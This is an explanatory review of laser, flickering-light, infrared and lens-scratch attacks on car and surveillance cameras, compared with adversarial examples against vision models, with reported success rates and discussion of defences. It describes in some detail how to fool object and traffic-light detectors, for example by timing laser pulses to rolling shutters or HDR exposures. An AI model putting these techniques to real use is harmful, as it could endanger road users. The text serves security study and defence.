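# Laser and light attacks on camera sensors compared with adversarial examples: which defences for machine vision carry over

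## How a camera makes an image and how adversarial examples change it

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Since 2013, researchers have mostly assumed that the attacker either edits the numbers that reach the model or puts a printed pattern in the scene. These are input-space attacks, which their designers describe as changes to the pixels a model receives. Hardware security researchers have meanwhile studied sensor attacks, which act on the camera's optics, sensor or readout circuit so that the camera records a false image. In optical injection, one form of sensor attack, the attacker sends light into the camera from a source they control.

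Most defences for machine vision come from work on input-space attacks. A defence carries over if it still works when the attacker acts on the sensor. This depends on how the camera turns light into numbers and which changes to those numbers the defence's designers planned for.

### From light to raw readings

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviews 77 papers on the security and robustness of vehicle cameras. It divides the imaging chain into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation, and the application that uses the image.

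Light enters a camera through one or more lenses. Dust, scratches and the rim of the aperture scatter some of the light, and the glass surfaces reflect a little of it back and forth. This stray light, called flare, lands on parts of the sensor where the scene is dark, so even without an attacker, one strong light changes pixels well outside its own outline. In *ISETHDR*, a simulation study of difficult driving scenes, Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) note that flare can hide a pedestrian who stands in front of a bright lamp.

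A grid of photosensitive elements, called pixels, sits behind the lens. Pixels cannot distinguish colours on their own, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of tiny colour filters. The most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, repeats a square of one red, one blue and two green filters. Each pixel then measures only one colour, and later processing estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Car cameras often have clear filters in place of some of the coloured ones.

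The photodiode in each pixel continuously turns photons into electric charge (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, *They See Me Rollin'*, 2021). The electronics empty the pixel, let charge build up for a set period, called the exposure time, and then measure it. A longer exposure gives a brighter image until the pixel reaches its saturation capacity, the most charge it can hold (*How to Evaluate Camera Sensitivity*, a guide by the camera maker Teledyne Vision Solutions). After that, more light doesn't change the pixel's reading, and any detail in that part of the scene is lost from the exposure. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives examples of this from public driving datasets, in which direct sunlight overexposes the frame or wipes out the details of the road.

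Too little light is also a problem. Liu and colleagues estimate that on a dark road, with the small pixels of modern sensors and an exposure of 16 milliseconds, a pixel may collect only a few dozen photons. Photons arrive at random, and the typical fluctuation is the square root of the average count. If a pixel collects 36 photons on average, a single reading will typically be off by about 6, a sixth of the signal. A longer exposure helps only up to a point. In a series of night photographs that Liu and colleagues took with a phone, a cyclist became clearer as the exposure rose from 5 to 40 milliseconds, but at 40 milliseconds flare from the headlights behind spread and covered much of the figure. A simulated series with a motorcyclist showed the same effect.

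Cameras set the exposure time automatically. According to *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026), a study of cameras that measure a driver's pulse, conventional methods use image statistics to calculate one setting for the whole camera at each instant. In an example from *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026), on the same application, the camera's algorithm steered the average brightness of the scene towards a middle grey. The dark roof and rear seats filled most of the frame, so the algorithm lengthened the exposure, and the driver's face saturated. Automatic exposure is a feedback loop in which the content of one part of the picture affects the brightness of every other part.

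### Shutters and merged exposures

A sensor with a global shutter exposes all its pixels during the same interval. A sensor with a rolling shutter exposes and reads its rows one after another, so it captures the bottom of the picture slightly later than the top. Most consumer cameras still have rolling shutters, mainly because of cost. A global shutter needs somewhere to store each pixel's charge until readout, and the cheap CMOS sensors that dominate the market usually lack that storage. Köhler and colleagues judged in 2021 that adding it was often not economically viable, although manufacturers do sell CMOS sensors with global shutters.

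The delay between rows causes visible faults in the picture. If a sensor takes 20 milliseconds to get from its first row to its last, a car crossing the view at 15 metres per second moves 30 centimetres in that time and appears to lean. Many LED lamps dim by switching on and off faster than the eye can follow, so some rows are exposed while the lamp is on and others while it is off, which leaves horizontal bars across the frame. The exposures of neighbouring rows usually overlap, so a brief flash brightens a group of rows together. A band is such a group when it is produced by an attacker's light and runs the full width of the frame.

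*ISETHDR* estimates that on a road at night, headlamps and street lamps can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas next to them. Most sensors cannot record that range in one shot, whatever the exposure time. High dynamic range (HDR) capture widens the range a camera can record. In temporal HDR, the camera takes several pictures in quick succession with different exposure times and merges them into one frame, using the short exposures for the bright regions and the long ones for the shadows.

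The simplest way to merge exposures is to divide each reading by its exposure time and combine the results, leaving out saturated pixels. On a sensor whose readings stop at 255, a bright spot might read 200 after 10 milliseconds and reach the limit after 40, so the merged image uses only the short exposure for that spot, which gives 20 units per millisecond. A dark spot that reads 3 and then 12 gives 0.3 units per millisecond in both exposures, and the longer one is less noisy. This method works only if the light stays the same from one exposure to the next. If a lamp comes on during the second exposure alone, the two readings describe different scenes, and no single merged value is correct. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier imaging research in which ordinary LED flicker spoiled HDR frames in this way.

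Single-shot HDR sensors avoid most of the problem by measuring bright and dark areas at the same time. In the split-pixel design that Liu and colleagues simulated, each pixel contains a large photodetector and a small one with a hundredth of its sensitivity. The sensor reads the large one at two levels of amplification and the small one at one, then combines the three readings. The car industry has reason to care about dynamic range, flare and flicker, and the IEEE standard on the image quality of automotive cameras covers all three (IEEE, 2025).

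### The image signal processor

The image signal processor (ISP) then turns the raw readings into a finished picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes the usual order of steps. The ISP first subtracts the black level, the small reading a pixel gives in total darkness. Demosaicing then fills in the two missing colours at each pixel. Denoising reduces random variation, and white balance scales the three colour channels so that grey surfaces look grey under the scene's light. A 3×3 matrix converts the sensor's own colours into standard ones. Tone mapping compresses the scene's wide range of brightness into the narrower range of a display. Finally, gamma encoding spaces the brightness levels to suit human vision.

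Much of this processing is for human viewers. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) points out that many ISP operations favour image quality over performance in machine vision. The details differ between manufacturers, who often keep them secret, so outside researchers usually have to treat the ISP as a black box. Several steps also mix neighbouring pixels or depend on the whole frame, so a change in the light at one pixel rarely affects only that pixel.

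After some cropping and scaling, the model receives an array with three numbers for each pixel, one per colour, commonly whole numbers from 0 to 255.

### What a model returns and how researchers score it

An image classifier returns one label for the whole picture, with a score for each class. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Driving systems rely on detectors because road scenes contain many objects.

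Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model's output is the one the attacker wanted. The figure means little without the rule for counting successes and attempts. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer, which is harder to get. Some researchers exclude images that the model got wrong before the attack, and others include them. For video, researchers can count single frames or whole encounters with an object, and the two methods can give very different rates.

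The usual measure of a detector's quality is mean average precision. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Suppose the test images contain four stop signs and the detector returns five boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Going down this list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, so at the three correct boxes it is 1, 1 and 3/4. The detector never finds the fourth sign, which scores 0. Average precision for stop signs is then (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69, and mean average precision is the average over all classes. A drop in mean average precision under attack roughly indicates the overall damage, but not whether the detector missed a particular sign that mattered.

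### A formal definition

Let x be a clean image, y its correct label and f the model. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an image x′ inside a small region B(x) around x for which f(x′) ≠ y. In the targeted version, f(x′) = t for some wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example using two classifiers, the model f₁ and a human annotator f₂. The altered image x′ is adversarial if f₁(x′) ≠ f₁(x) while f₂(x′) = f₂(x), and if the features the human relies on differ between x and x′ by less than a threshold δ. This definition is closer to what most people mean by the term, but it is hard to use because nobody can write down the features a human relies on. Researchers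 generally use B(x) instead and measure distances between pixel values.

The region B(x), called the perturbation set, contains every image an attacker can make from x under a given threat model (the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do). Most papers use one of two kinds of perturbation set.

The first contains every image within a distance ε of the original:

B(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

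The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that reduces many differences to one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, found by squaring the changes, adding them up and taking the square root. For example, if an image has four grey pixels with the values 100, 120, 140 and 160, changing them to 104, 116, 144 and 156 alters each by 4, so the L-infinity distance is 4 and the L2 distance is √(16 + 16 + 16 + 16) = 8. Changing only the first pixel, to 108, gives a distance of 8 under both norms. A limit of ε = 4 under L-infinity therefore allows the first change but not the second, while ε = 8 under L2 allows both.

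The gap between the two norms grows with image size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. If an attacker shifts each by 4, which a viewer would hardly notice, the L2 distance is about 1,550. Readers therefore need to know the norm and the scale of the pixel values to interpret a value of ε.

The other standard set is the patch. Here the attacker controls every pixel in one small connected region R and nothing outside it:

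B(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every pixel i outside R }

Usually the attacker may also choose where R goes, and the set then includes the images for every permitted position. Inside R there is no limit on the change. A square of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of a 224-by-224 image, yet turning one black pixel white in it already produces an L-infinity distance of 255, the largest possible. Small-distance sets therefore exclude such a patch, while the patch set excludes a faint change spread over the entire image. The patch also doesn't have to go unnoticed, since a driver would see a sticker on a stop sign and still read the sign as "stop". Light shone into a lens need not stay within either the small-distance set or the patch set, which matters for certified defences because their proofs cover only one stated perturbation set.

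### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how changing any pixel would shift the output. A black-box attacker cannot see the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can send images to the model and see either the full set of scores or only the final label. Others cannot query the model at all, so they design the attack on a model of their own and hope that it transfers, as attacks often do between models trained for the same task.

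An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. A researcher who knows every parameter of a network is not necessarily an adaptive attacker, since they may still run a standard attack that takes no account of the defence. Tests that use only such attacks are weak evidence that a defence works.

None of these labels specifies what the attacker can physically reach. Köhler and colleagues, for example, assumed an attacker who could point a light at the lens but had no access to the camera or its video. In many digital experiments, the attacker can set each pixel exactly, and no camera is involved.

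### From edited pixels to printed patches

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a well-trained classifier fail. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a method that calculates such changes in one step. By 2018 a version that repeats this step, projected gradient descent, had become the standard way to test a model, and Yan and Yin still call it the de facto choice among attacks of its type.

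These attacks changed the digital input directly. Researchers then printed adversarial images, photographed the prints and found that some still fooled the model, so an attacker no longer needed access to the digital input. Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the printed adversarial patch in 2017. Other researchers made a three-dimensional object that a classifier misidentified from many angles, and others put stickers on traffic signs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' list of later physical attacks includes patterned clothing and projected light.

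*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes what goes wrong when a delicate pattern is printed. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and the viewing angle and the light keep changing. With distance, neighbouring colours blend and fine detail disappears. The choice of camera can also matter a good deal, as one would expect given the many processing steps between lens and model.

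In principle, designers can make a pattern work under varied conditions by judging its average effect over many simulated views, in which it is turned, resized, brightened, dimmed and made noisy. Patterns that do well on average tend to have coarse shapes that survive a change of conditions. Designers also favour smooth transitions and colours that a printer can reproduce. Tests usually follow a mixed threat model, as Bagley and colleagues do, in which the attacker designs the patch with full knowledge of one detector and expects it to work on detectors the attacker has never seen.

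### Do laboratory attacks work on production cars?

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The researchers altered speed-limit signs and fooled the sign reader of a car on the road, without access to the model inside. For some years it was natural to assume that most published attacks would also work on commercial systems.

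*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested this by trying attacks from the academic literature on the sign recognition of production cars. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than the earlier papers had suggested. Some worked reliably against a particular commercial system, but success against one car or type of sign was a poor predictor of success against another.

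Transfer is surely part of the explanation. Carmakers do not publish their models, so every attack in the study had to be developed on a research model and then work on an unknown one. The researchers also point to a feature they call spatial memorisation. Once a commercial system has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position. Academic tests had mostly counted single frames, and such a count can be badly misleading when the system has a memory.

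Suppose a car films a sign in 20 frames and each frame is independent, although real frames are not. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames keeps it off the dashboard only if it succeeds in all 20, and the chance of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A fake sign may need to be detected only once for the system to store it. If a pattern passes for a speed limit in 10% of frames, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That figure would be lower for a system that waits for several detections in a row before it accepts a sign. The study measures success against the whole system because the rate per frame can be so different, and some of its findings contradict claims in the earlier papers.

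A later result fits the pattern. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose group overlaps with the NDSS team, made images that look like ordinary logos or street art but that sign detectors read as traffic signs. They report a 97% success rate on the commercial systems of two leading car brands, with two types of sign. The sample is narrow, and better transfer between models probably accounts for some of the gain over earlier attacks. The memory probably helped too, because it favours the attacker in a fake-sign attack. The failures in the NDSS study therefore don't prove that the models in production cars resist adversarial examples. Some of the protection came from a rule applied to the model's output, and that rule protects real signs far better than it keeps out false ones.

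## What light shone into a camera has been shown to do

The simplest form of optical injection is blinding, in which the attacker shines so much light into the camera that it can no longer record the scene. Later attacks use flickering light to change only part of the picture or make the camera's own processing spoil the frame. Most of the published work is about cars. Some of the results come from measurements on real cameras and others from simulations, which are weaker evidence of what would happen on a road.

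### Blinding

A camera copes with a bright lamp by shortening its exposure and lowering its gain, the amplification of the signal from the pixels. If the pixels still saturate with both at their minimum, the camera is blinded. In 2015 Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, tried to blind a commercial camera that warns drivers of collisions and lane departures. They put a chequered board in front of it, shone several lamps and a laser into the lens at close range, and compared the grey levels in the picture with the light on and off. The laser hid the board. Several of the lamps changed the picture drastically in a dark room, but most had little effect in a lit room, because the camera had already turned down its sensitivity.

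The team also switched lights on suddenly to see how long the camera's automatic controls took to settle. In their main example, the picture was useless for the five seconds the lamp was on and for 0.3 seconds after it went off. Under the laser, the picture never settled.

A year later, Yan, Xu and Liu reported a similar bench test in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*. A lamp pointed straight at the lens turned the whole frame white, and a laser wiped out the picture for about three seconds. At very close range, the laser also damaged the sensor permanently. An infrared lamp had no effect, probably because a filter in the camera blocked it. Some self-driving cars do without such a filter to see better in the dark, according to *Invisible Reflections* (2024), a study of infrared light reflected off traffic signs.

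Researchers still use blinding as a test case. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment that blinded the depth camera of a small research car to degrade its obstacle detection and braking. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) reports that laser interference can lower the accuracy of object recognition even when the attacker doesn't adjust it. The interference can also disturb how a car combines data from its camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

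Köhler and colleagues point out two drawbacks of blinding for an attacker. First, even a simple brightness limit can detect a frame that suddenly turns white, and the car can then slow down or alert the driver. Second, in bright surroundings the light often spoils only the area around itself and tints the rest of the frame. The tint has little effect on object detectors because they rely mostly on edges and fine detail.

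An attacker would gain more by making the camera record something false but believable. In 2016 Yan, Xu and Liu deceived a car's ultrasonic sensors in this way and, less reliably, its radar, but they thought it extremely difficult to do with cameras. The rolling shutter has since turned out to give attackers a limited way to do it.

### Why a flickering light leaves bands

A rolling shutter exposes its rows in turn, so a flickering light brightens only the rows that are collecting charge while it is on, and these form a band. The exposure time sets the band's minimum height. If a sensor starts a new row at every tick of a clock and exposes each row for three ticks, a flash much shorter than one tick reaches the three rows open at that moment. With an exposure of 300 ticks, the same flash reaches 300 rows. With long exposures, an attacker therefore cannot disturb a small part of the picture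 without also disturbing the rows around it.

Long exposures also make the result harder to predict. The camera sets its exposure time automatically, so an attacker has to estimate it. In the worst case Köhler and colleagues calculated for one set of conditions, a bad estimate made the band more than four times as tall as intended.

The height at which the band appears depends on when the light comes on during the frame. In Köhler and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has no access to the video, so the bands fall at random heights. The attack is untargeted, in the terms of the previous section, because the attacker cannot choose which object the bands cover.

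The team tested the effect on seven cameras with rolling shutters, including a webcam, home security cameras, a surveillance camera and a phone. They placed a printed picture of a busy junction in front of each camera and shone a flickering laser at the lens. Bands appeared in the images from all seven, but not in those from an eighth camera, which had a global shutter. The team also measured the bands on two of the cameras under controlled conditions, and the heights closely matched the predictions of their shutter model. These results leave little doubt that the rolling shutter causes the bands.

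### How many objects the bands hide

The evidence about object detection comes from simulation. Köhler and colleagues recorded bands from one of the cameras in near darkness and overlaid them on 50 videos from a public driving dataset and 25 from a surveillance dataset. They ran two object detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, on the resulting frames, about 7 million in total. They counted an object as hidden if the detector drew a box around it in the clean frame but drew no box in the altered frame that overlapped the first by more than half, using the overlap measure from mean average precision.

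The team report in the abstract that an attacker could hide up to 75% of objects. The detailed results give up to 90% for SSD, which trades accuracy for speed, and up to 65% for Faster R-CNN. These are all peak figures, from the conditions and attack settings that hid the most objects. The detectors were several years old by 2021, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

In a real attack, the injected light and the light from the scene reach the sensor and go through the image signal processor together. In the overlay simulation, the researchers processed the two separately and then added the finished pictures. They accept that the simulation doesn't fully reproduce how a camera behaves under attack. In particular, it leaves out automatic exposure and focus, although most of their attack settings did not trigger either on the real cameras.

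They also compared how easily the bands and blinding could be detected, again on simulated frames. A program measured how much each frame differed from the one before, with its threshold set high enough to avoid false alarms. In one scenario it caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the band attacks, because a few thin bands often changed the picture no more than the normal movement of cars and scenery did.

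To test how missed objects might affect driving, the team added the bands to the main camera of a car in a driving simulator. When a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, it collided in 5% of runs without the attack. With the attack, it collided in 67% of runs using SSD and 47% using Faster R-CNN. When a cyclist crossed, the collision rate rose from 15% to 65% with SSD and from 0% to 97% with Faster R-CNN. The car usually still braked, but too late. It used its lidar only to work out its own position, so no other sensor could make up for what the camera missed. The simulation shows what could happen to a car that relies on one camera to detect objects, but it is weak evidence about a car with several independent ways of detecting a pedestrian.

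### Traffic lights

In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), two of whom had worked on the 2016 blinding tests, attacked software that finds a traffic light in the picture and reads its colour. They tried to lay a coloured band over the lamp so that the software would mistake red for green or green for red. The software still had to find the traffic light, because a car can tell from its map that a signal is missing and take precautions.

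Light injected into a camera can alter parts of the picture that it never reaches. While exploring a laser's effects on a camera, the team noticed that coloured light on one part of the frame could mislead the automatic white balance, which then shifted the colours elsewhere. Moving bands could also make the camera lose focus.

The first test simulated the attack on 498 traffic lights in public driving images. The researchers chose the best settings for each light. Even so, the software classified red as green in only about 18% of cases, and green as red in about 34%.

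They then shone lasers at five cameras facing a real traffic light, with nothing moving. Two recognition programs processed the pictures. On average, the programs read red as green in 20.5% of cases and green as red in 45%. They failed to find the traffic light in another 35% and 27% of cases respectively.

The rates behind these averages varied widely between cameras. The most vulnerable camera had a sensor that the researchers believed Tesla used, and its rates were 30% for red to green and 86% for green to red. With another camera, one of the programs never mistook red for green. Mistaking red for green is the more dangerous error, and in the stationary tests it was also harder to cause.

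Two further tests used a car moving at no more than 20 kilometres per hour on a closed site. In the first, the laser sat inside the car, so the light always reached the camera. The software misread the traffic light over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 trials, or 85%. In the second, a person at the roadside aimed the laser by hand at the camera as the car approached or reversed, and the attack succeeded in 25 of 88 trials, or 28.4%.

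The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 68% to 94% for the first test and 20% to 39% for the second.

Missing the camera explains only a little of the drop. The person kept the light on the lens in 77 of the 88 trials, which is 87.5%, although the paper prints 89.8%. Even if all 25 successes came from those 77 trials, the software misread the traffic light in only about a third of them. Yan and colleagues attribute the rest of the drop to unsteady light from hand aiming. That fits their earlier finding that small changes in brightness could decide whether the attack worked, especially when they tried to make the software read red as green.

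The roadside figure is the better guide to real-world risk, but it may still overstate it, because the car was slow, the site was closed, and the team had studied the camera and the traffic light beforehand. However, the researchers expect better equipment to raise the rate. At 28.4% per attempt, an attack on one chosen car at one chosen moment is unreliable. An attacker at a busy junction who doesn't care which car is affected can keep trying, and the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is about 81%.

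From the roadside, red to green worked in 16 of 38 trials (42%) and green to red in 9 of 50 (18%), whereas green to red had worked more often in the stationary tests. It's hard to say why the order reversed, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

No real car acted on a misread signal in these trials. The team studied the consequences in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving system. They replayed the best results from the moving tests as the colour of a virtual traffic light. The virtual car began to brake or move off within half a second of a sudden change. In some runs it drove through a red light into other traffic, and in others it stopped in the middle of the junction. The simulation shows that a sustained misreading can be dangerous, but not how often one would occur, because the researchers replayed only their best results.

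### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Bands come from the shutter, but the FLASH attack by Domeke and colleagues targets temporal HDR, which works only if the light stays the same from one exposure to the next. The attack breaks that condition with pulses of light that add more to some exposures than to others, because the exposures differ in length and start at different times.

The dark spot from the previous section reads 12 after the longer exposure of 40 milliseconds, and both exposures give a rate of 0.3 units per millisecond. If a pulse adds 100 units to the longer exposure only, its reading becomes 112, or 2.8 units per millisecond. A plain average of the two rates is then 1.55, about five times the true brightness.

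The extra light can make the finished picture darker. Domeke and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The merged values may be so high that tone mapping compresses the frame as if the whole scene were bright. Or the longer exposure may saturate, so the merging step discards it and uses only the short exposures, which contain very little detail in the shadows. The team could not check either explanation inside commercial cameras because manufacturers don't give access to the separate exposures.

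The researchers tested eight camera platforms. Seven were cameras facing a test board in a dim room, one of which ran without HDR for comparison. The eighth was a driver-assistance device in a car. For the seven cameras, the researchers compared FLASH with steady light of matching brightness and with flashes at random intervals. This is a good design because any bright light will disrupt a camera in a dark room, and the comparisons test whether the timing of the pulses adds to the effect.

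The main results are for extreme darkening, where a frame is at least 80% darker than the matching frame in the comparison recording. When the comparison recording used steady light, this happened in 50.0% of frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% on a Wyze security camera. When it used random flashes, the rates were 24.9% and 33.5%.

These figures give the share of frames that were extremely dark compared with the scene under steady light, not compared with a normal picture. In one comparison from the Wyze camera, brightness was 11.2 in the unlit scene, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under FLASH. The unlit scene was already 84% darker than the scene under steady light, so a frame only as dark as the unlit scene would count as extreme darkening. Compared with the unlit scene, FLASH lowered the brightness by about a fifth.

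The Wyze camera's response is a better sign that the timing matters. In all ten FLASH trials, the camera switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does when visibility is poor. It did not do this in any of the ten trials with steady light or the ten with random flashes.

On two of the other cameras, FLASH mainly brightened the picture, and on another it reduced contrast around the target without darkening the whole frame. On the camera without HDR, more than a quarter of the frames were at least 50% darker than under steady light, although only 1% were at least 80% darker. Strong pulsed light can evidently disturb even a camera that doesn't merge exposures. HDR probably caused the worst darkening, but the experiments don't isolate it as the cause.

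For the test in a car, the team used a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was parked, and the team placed the light a few metres in front of the camera because that position favoured the attack. In 23% of the frames they compared, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than without the attack. In the worst frame, a measure of the contrast between the cone and its background fell by 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter instead, and the main problem was glare.

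OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked the way. Under FLASH, it showed neither. The researchers could not see what the software had detected or planned, and they state that the test does not establish a failure of object detection, planning or vehicle control. Like the two rolling-shutter studies, theirs did not test real light on a full-sized car while it was driving itself.

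### Timing and daylight

All these attacks need a clear line from the light source to the lens, but they differ in how precisely the attacker must time the light. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a study of printed patches that deceive traffic-light detectors, objects that the traffic-light attack requires the attacker to synchronise with the camera and track the car. Yan and colleagues largely concede this about timing. The attacker has to know the camera's frame rate to keep the band from drifting, so the same settings won't work on every camera. Even then, the attacker can't predict exactly where the band will fall without feedback, and the team treat its position as random. A taller band is more likely to cover the lamp, but also more likely to hide the whole traffic light or disturb the detection of cars and lanes, which could alert the system.

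Köhler and colleagues' attack needs no exact synchronisation because it does not aim at any particular object. FLASH needs none either, because it only has to light the exposures unequally. It still depends on how the pulses overlap with the exposures, and that overlap can drift during an attack because many cameras run at slightly irregular frame rates.

The effect of the injected light depends on the surrounding light. In bright sunshine a camera uses very short exposures, so each row collects little of the injected light. The resulting bands are thin and faint, and they hid fewer objects in the simulations of Köhler and colleagues. As the surrounding light fades, the camera lengthens its exposures and the bands become stronger and taller. At night even a brief flash covers a large part of the frame, so the attack loses the fine detail that distinguishes it from blinding.

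FLASH works best in the dark. Domeke and colleagues found that in simulated daylight it changed the picture's brightness by less than about 8%, even at the closest range. In simulated night scenes it could turn the frame almost black at close range, but the effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres.

Tests on two real cameras, with the unlit scene as the reference, showed the same dependence on surrounding light. FLASH made the phone's typical frame about 60 units brighter in a completely dark room and about 5 units darker in ordinary room light. The phone's response also fell by about four fifths between the nearest and farthest positions tested and by about three quarters when the light pointed 30 degrees away from the camera.

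## Borderline cases between attacks on the scene and attacks on the sensor

A printed patch changes the scene in front of the camera, while a laser shone into the lens changes only the recorded image. Several published attacks fit neither description well, such as shining a lamp on a traffic sign or making a scratch on the lens that has no effect until a car's headlights hit it.

There are at least three ways to decide whether a borderline case is a sensor attack. The first is to trace the path of the attacker's energy. The attack is on the sensor if the energy goes straight from the attacker's device into the camera, and on the scene if it arrives by way of an object. The second is to ask whether a person at the scene could see the change that the camera records. The third is to test whether the effect depends on how the camera works, by swapping the camera for another common design, such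 as one with a global shutter or an infrared filter. If the false image disappears, the attack is on the sensor.

In simple cases, the three criteria give the same classification. Anyone can see a printed patch, and nearly any camera records it. The laser bands that Köhler and colleagues produced entered through the lens, were invisible to bystanders and did not appear on a camera with a global shutter. Blinding is harder to classify, because enough light overwhelms any camera and would also dazzle a person in the beam.

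### Lamps that flicker too fast to see

*Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that lights objects with coloured LED lamps flickering faster than people can notice. A person saw an evenly lit coffee mug, while a camera with a rolling shutter recorded coloured stripes across it. An image classifier took the mug for perfume in 84% of photographs from varied positions. The attack succeeded in 79% of photographs of a second object.

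The team could not make the classifier output any wrong label they chose, because stripes can change an image only in certain ways. In simulation, a street sign was classified as a monitor 99% of the time, but a rifle was classified as binoculars only 35% of the time. As with the laser bands, longer exposures blurred the stripes, and the attack stopped working at the longest exposures.

In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the same effect to road signs in an attack called GhostStripe. A moving car films a sign in many frames, and stripes that drift across the sign would produce a different reading each time. On an outdoor test site, GhostStripe kept the classifier's output wrong in up to 94% of frames. A targeted version reached 97%, but it required physical access to the car beforehand. In a stationary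 test, the team made the classifier label an 80 km/h sign as a stop sign 99.6% of the time when they knew its internals, and 10.9% when they did not.

In both studies the lamp's light reaches the camera only after bouncing off an object, so these are attacks on the scene by the energy criterion. They are attacks on the sensor by the other two criteria, because people see nothing odd and a global shutter would record no stripes. Sayles and colleagues describe their attacker as someone who can only change an object's appearance, but that appearance changes only for the camera, not for a person.

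The route the light takes also affects what the attacker can do to the image. In slightly simplified form, Sayles and colleagues model each pixel, at column x and row y, as

I(x, y) = A(x, y) + L(x, y) · g(y)

Here A is the picture under ordinary light, L is what the lamp would add at full power, and g(y) is the lamp's average output while row y was exposed, on a scale from 0 to 1. All pixels in a row share the same g, but L depends on the surface. Suppose a white part of the mug reads 60 in ordinary light and the lamp could add 100. A dark logo beside it reflects a tenth as much, so it reads 6 and the lamp could add 10. In a row where g is 0.5, the two pixels read 110 and 11, so the white part is still ten times as bright as the logo. Light sent straight into the lens does not depend on the surface. If it added 50 to both pixels, they would read 110 and 56, and the logo would lose most of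 its contrast.

Sayles and colleagues set no limit on how far their stripes could change the pixel values, because people could not see the flicker. An attack that is invisible to people at the scene can therefore change the image far more than a small-distance perturbation set allows.

### Near-infrared patterns on signs

Camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected patterns of this light onto traffic signs. Parts of the sign changed colour in images from a camera without an infrared filter. The attack's success rate reached 100% indoors and in some outdoor tests. When the team drove past at up to 30 km/h, the classifier was wrong in about 80% to 99% of frames, depending on the test.

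The criteria conflict here, as they do for the flickering lamps. The light bounces off the sign, but people cannot see it and a filter would remove it.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) put a small spinning near-infrared display in front of a sign and write that their attack operates at the sensor level. The display sends light straight into the lens, as every illuminated advertisement and traffic light does. If that were enough to make it a sensor attack, showing a false picture on a roadside screen would be one too. The energy criterion does not clearly classify such cases without a rule for whether the light source counts as part of the scene.

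Two further tests by the same team show that the other criteria reveal little about the effect on the model. The first test used one type of sensor with and without an infrared filter. Two classifiers misread every image of the sign without the filter and none with it. By the dependence criterion, this is clearly a sensor attack.

The team then built a visible-light version. Blue, cyan and magenta discs fooled the classifier in every frame at all four distances tested, but red, green and yellow ones were much less effective. People can see these discs, and an infrared filter does not remove them, so the visible display is an attack on the scene. Yet the infrared display had appeared magenta in the camera's images, so a magenta disc in the same position gives the classifier much the same input.

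### A scratch on the lens cover

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SLASH, in which the attacker makes a small scratch on a camera's lens or protective cover and leaves, without sending any energy at the camera. When a bright, compact light such as a headlamp shines through the scratch, it spreads into a streak across the picture. Software that estimates distance from a single image can then misjudge how far away a vehicle is.

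On images from a public driving dataset with simulated streaks, the software placed vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. The design of the scratch mattered, since random scratches moved the estimate by only about 3% on average in the case with the 32% error.

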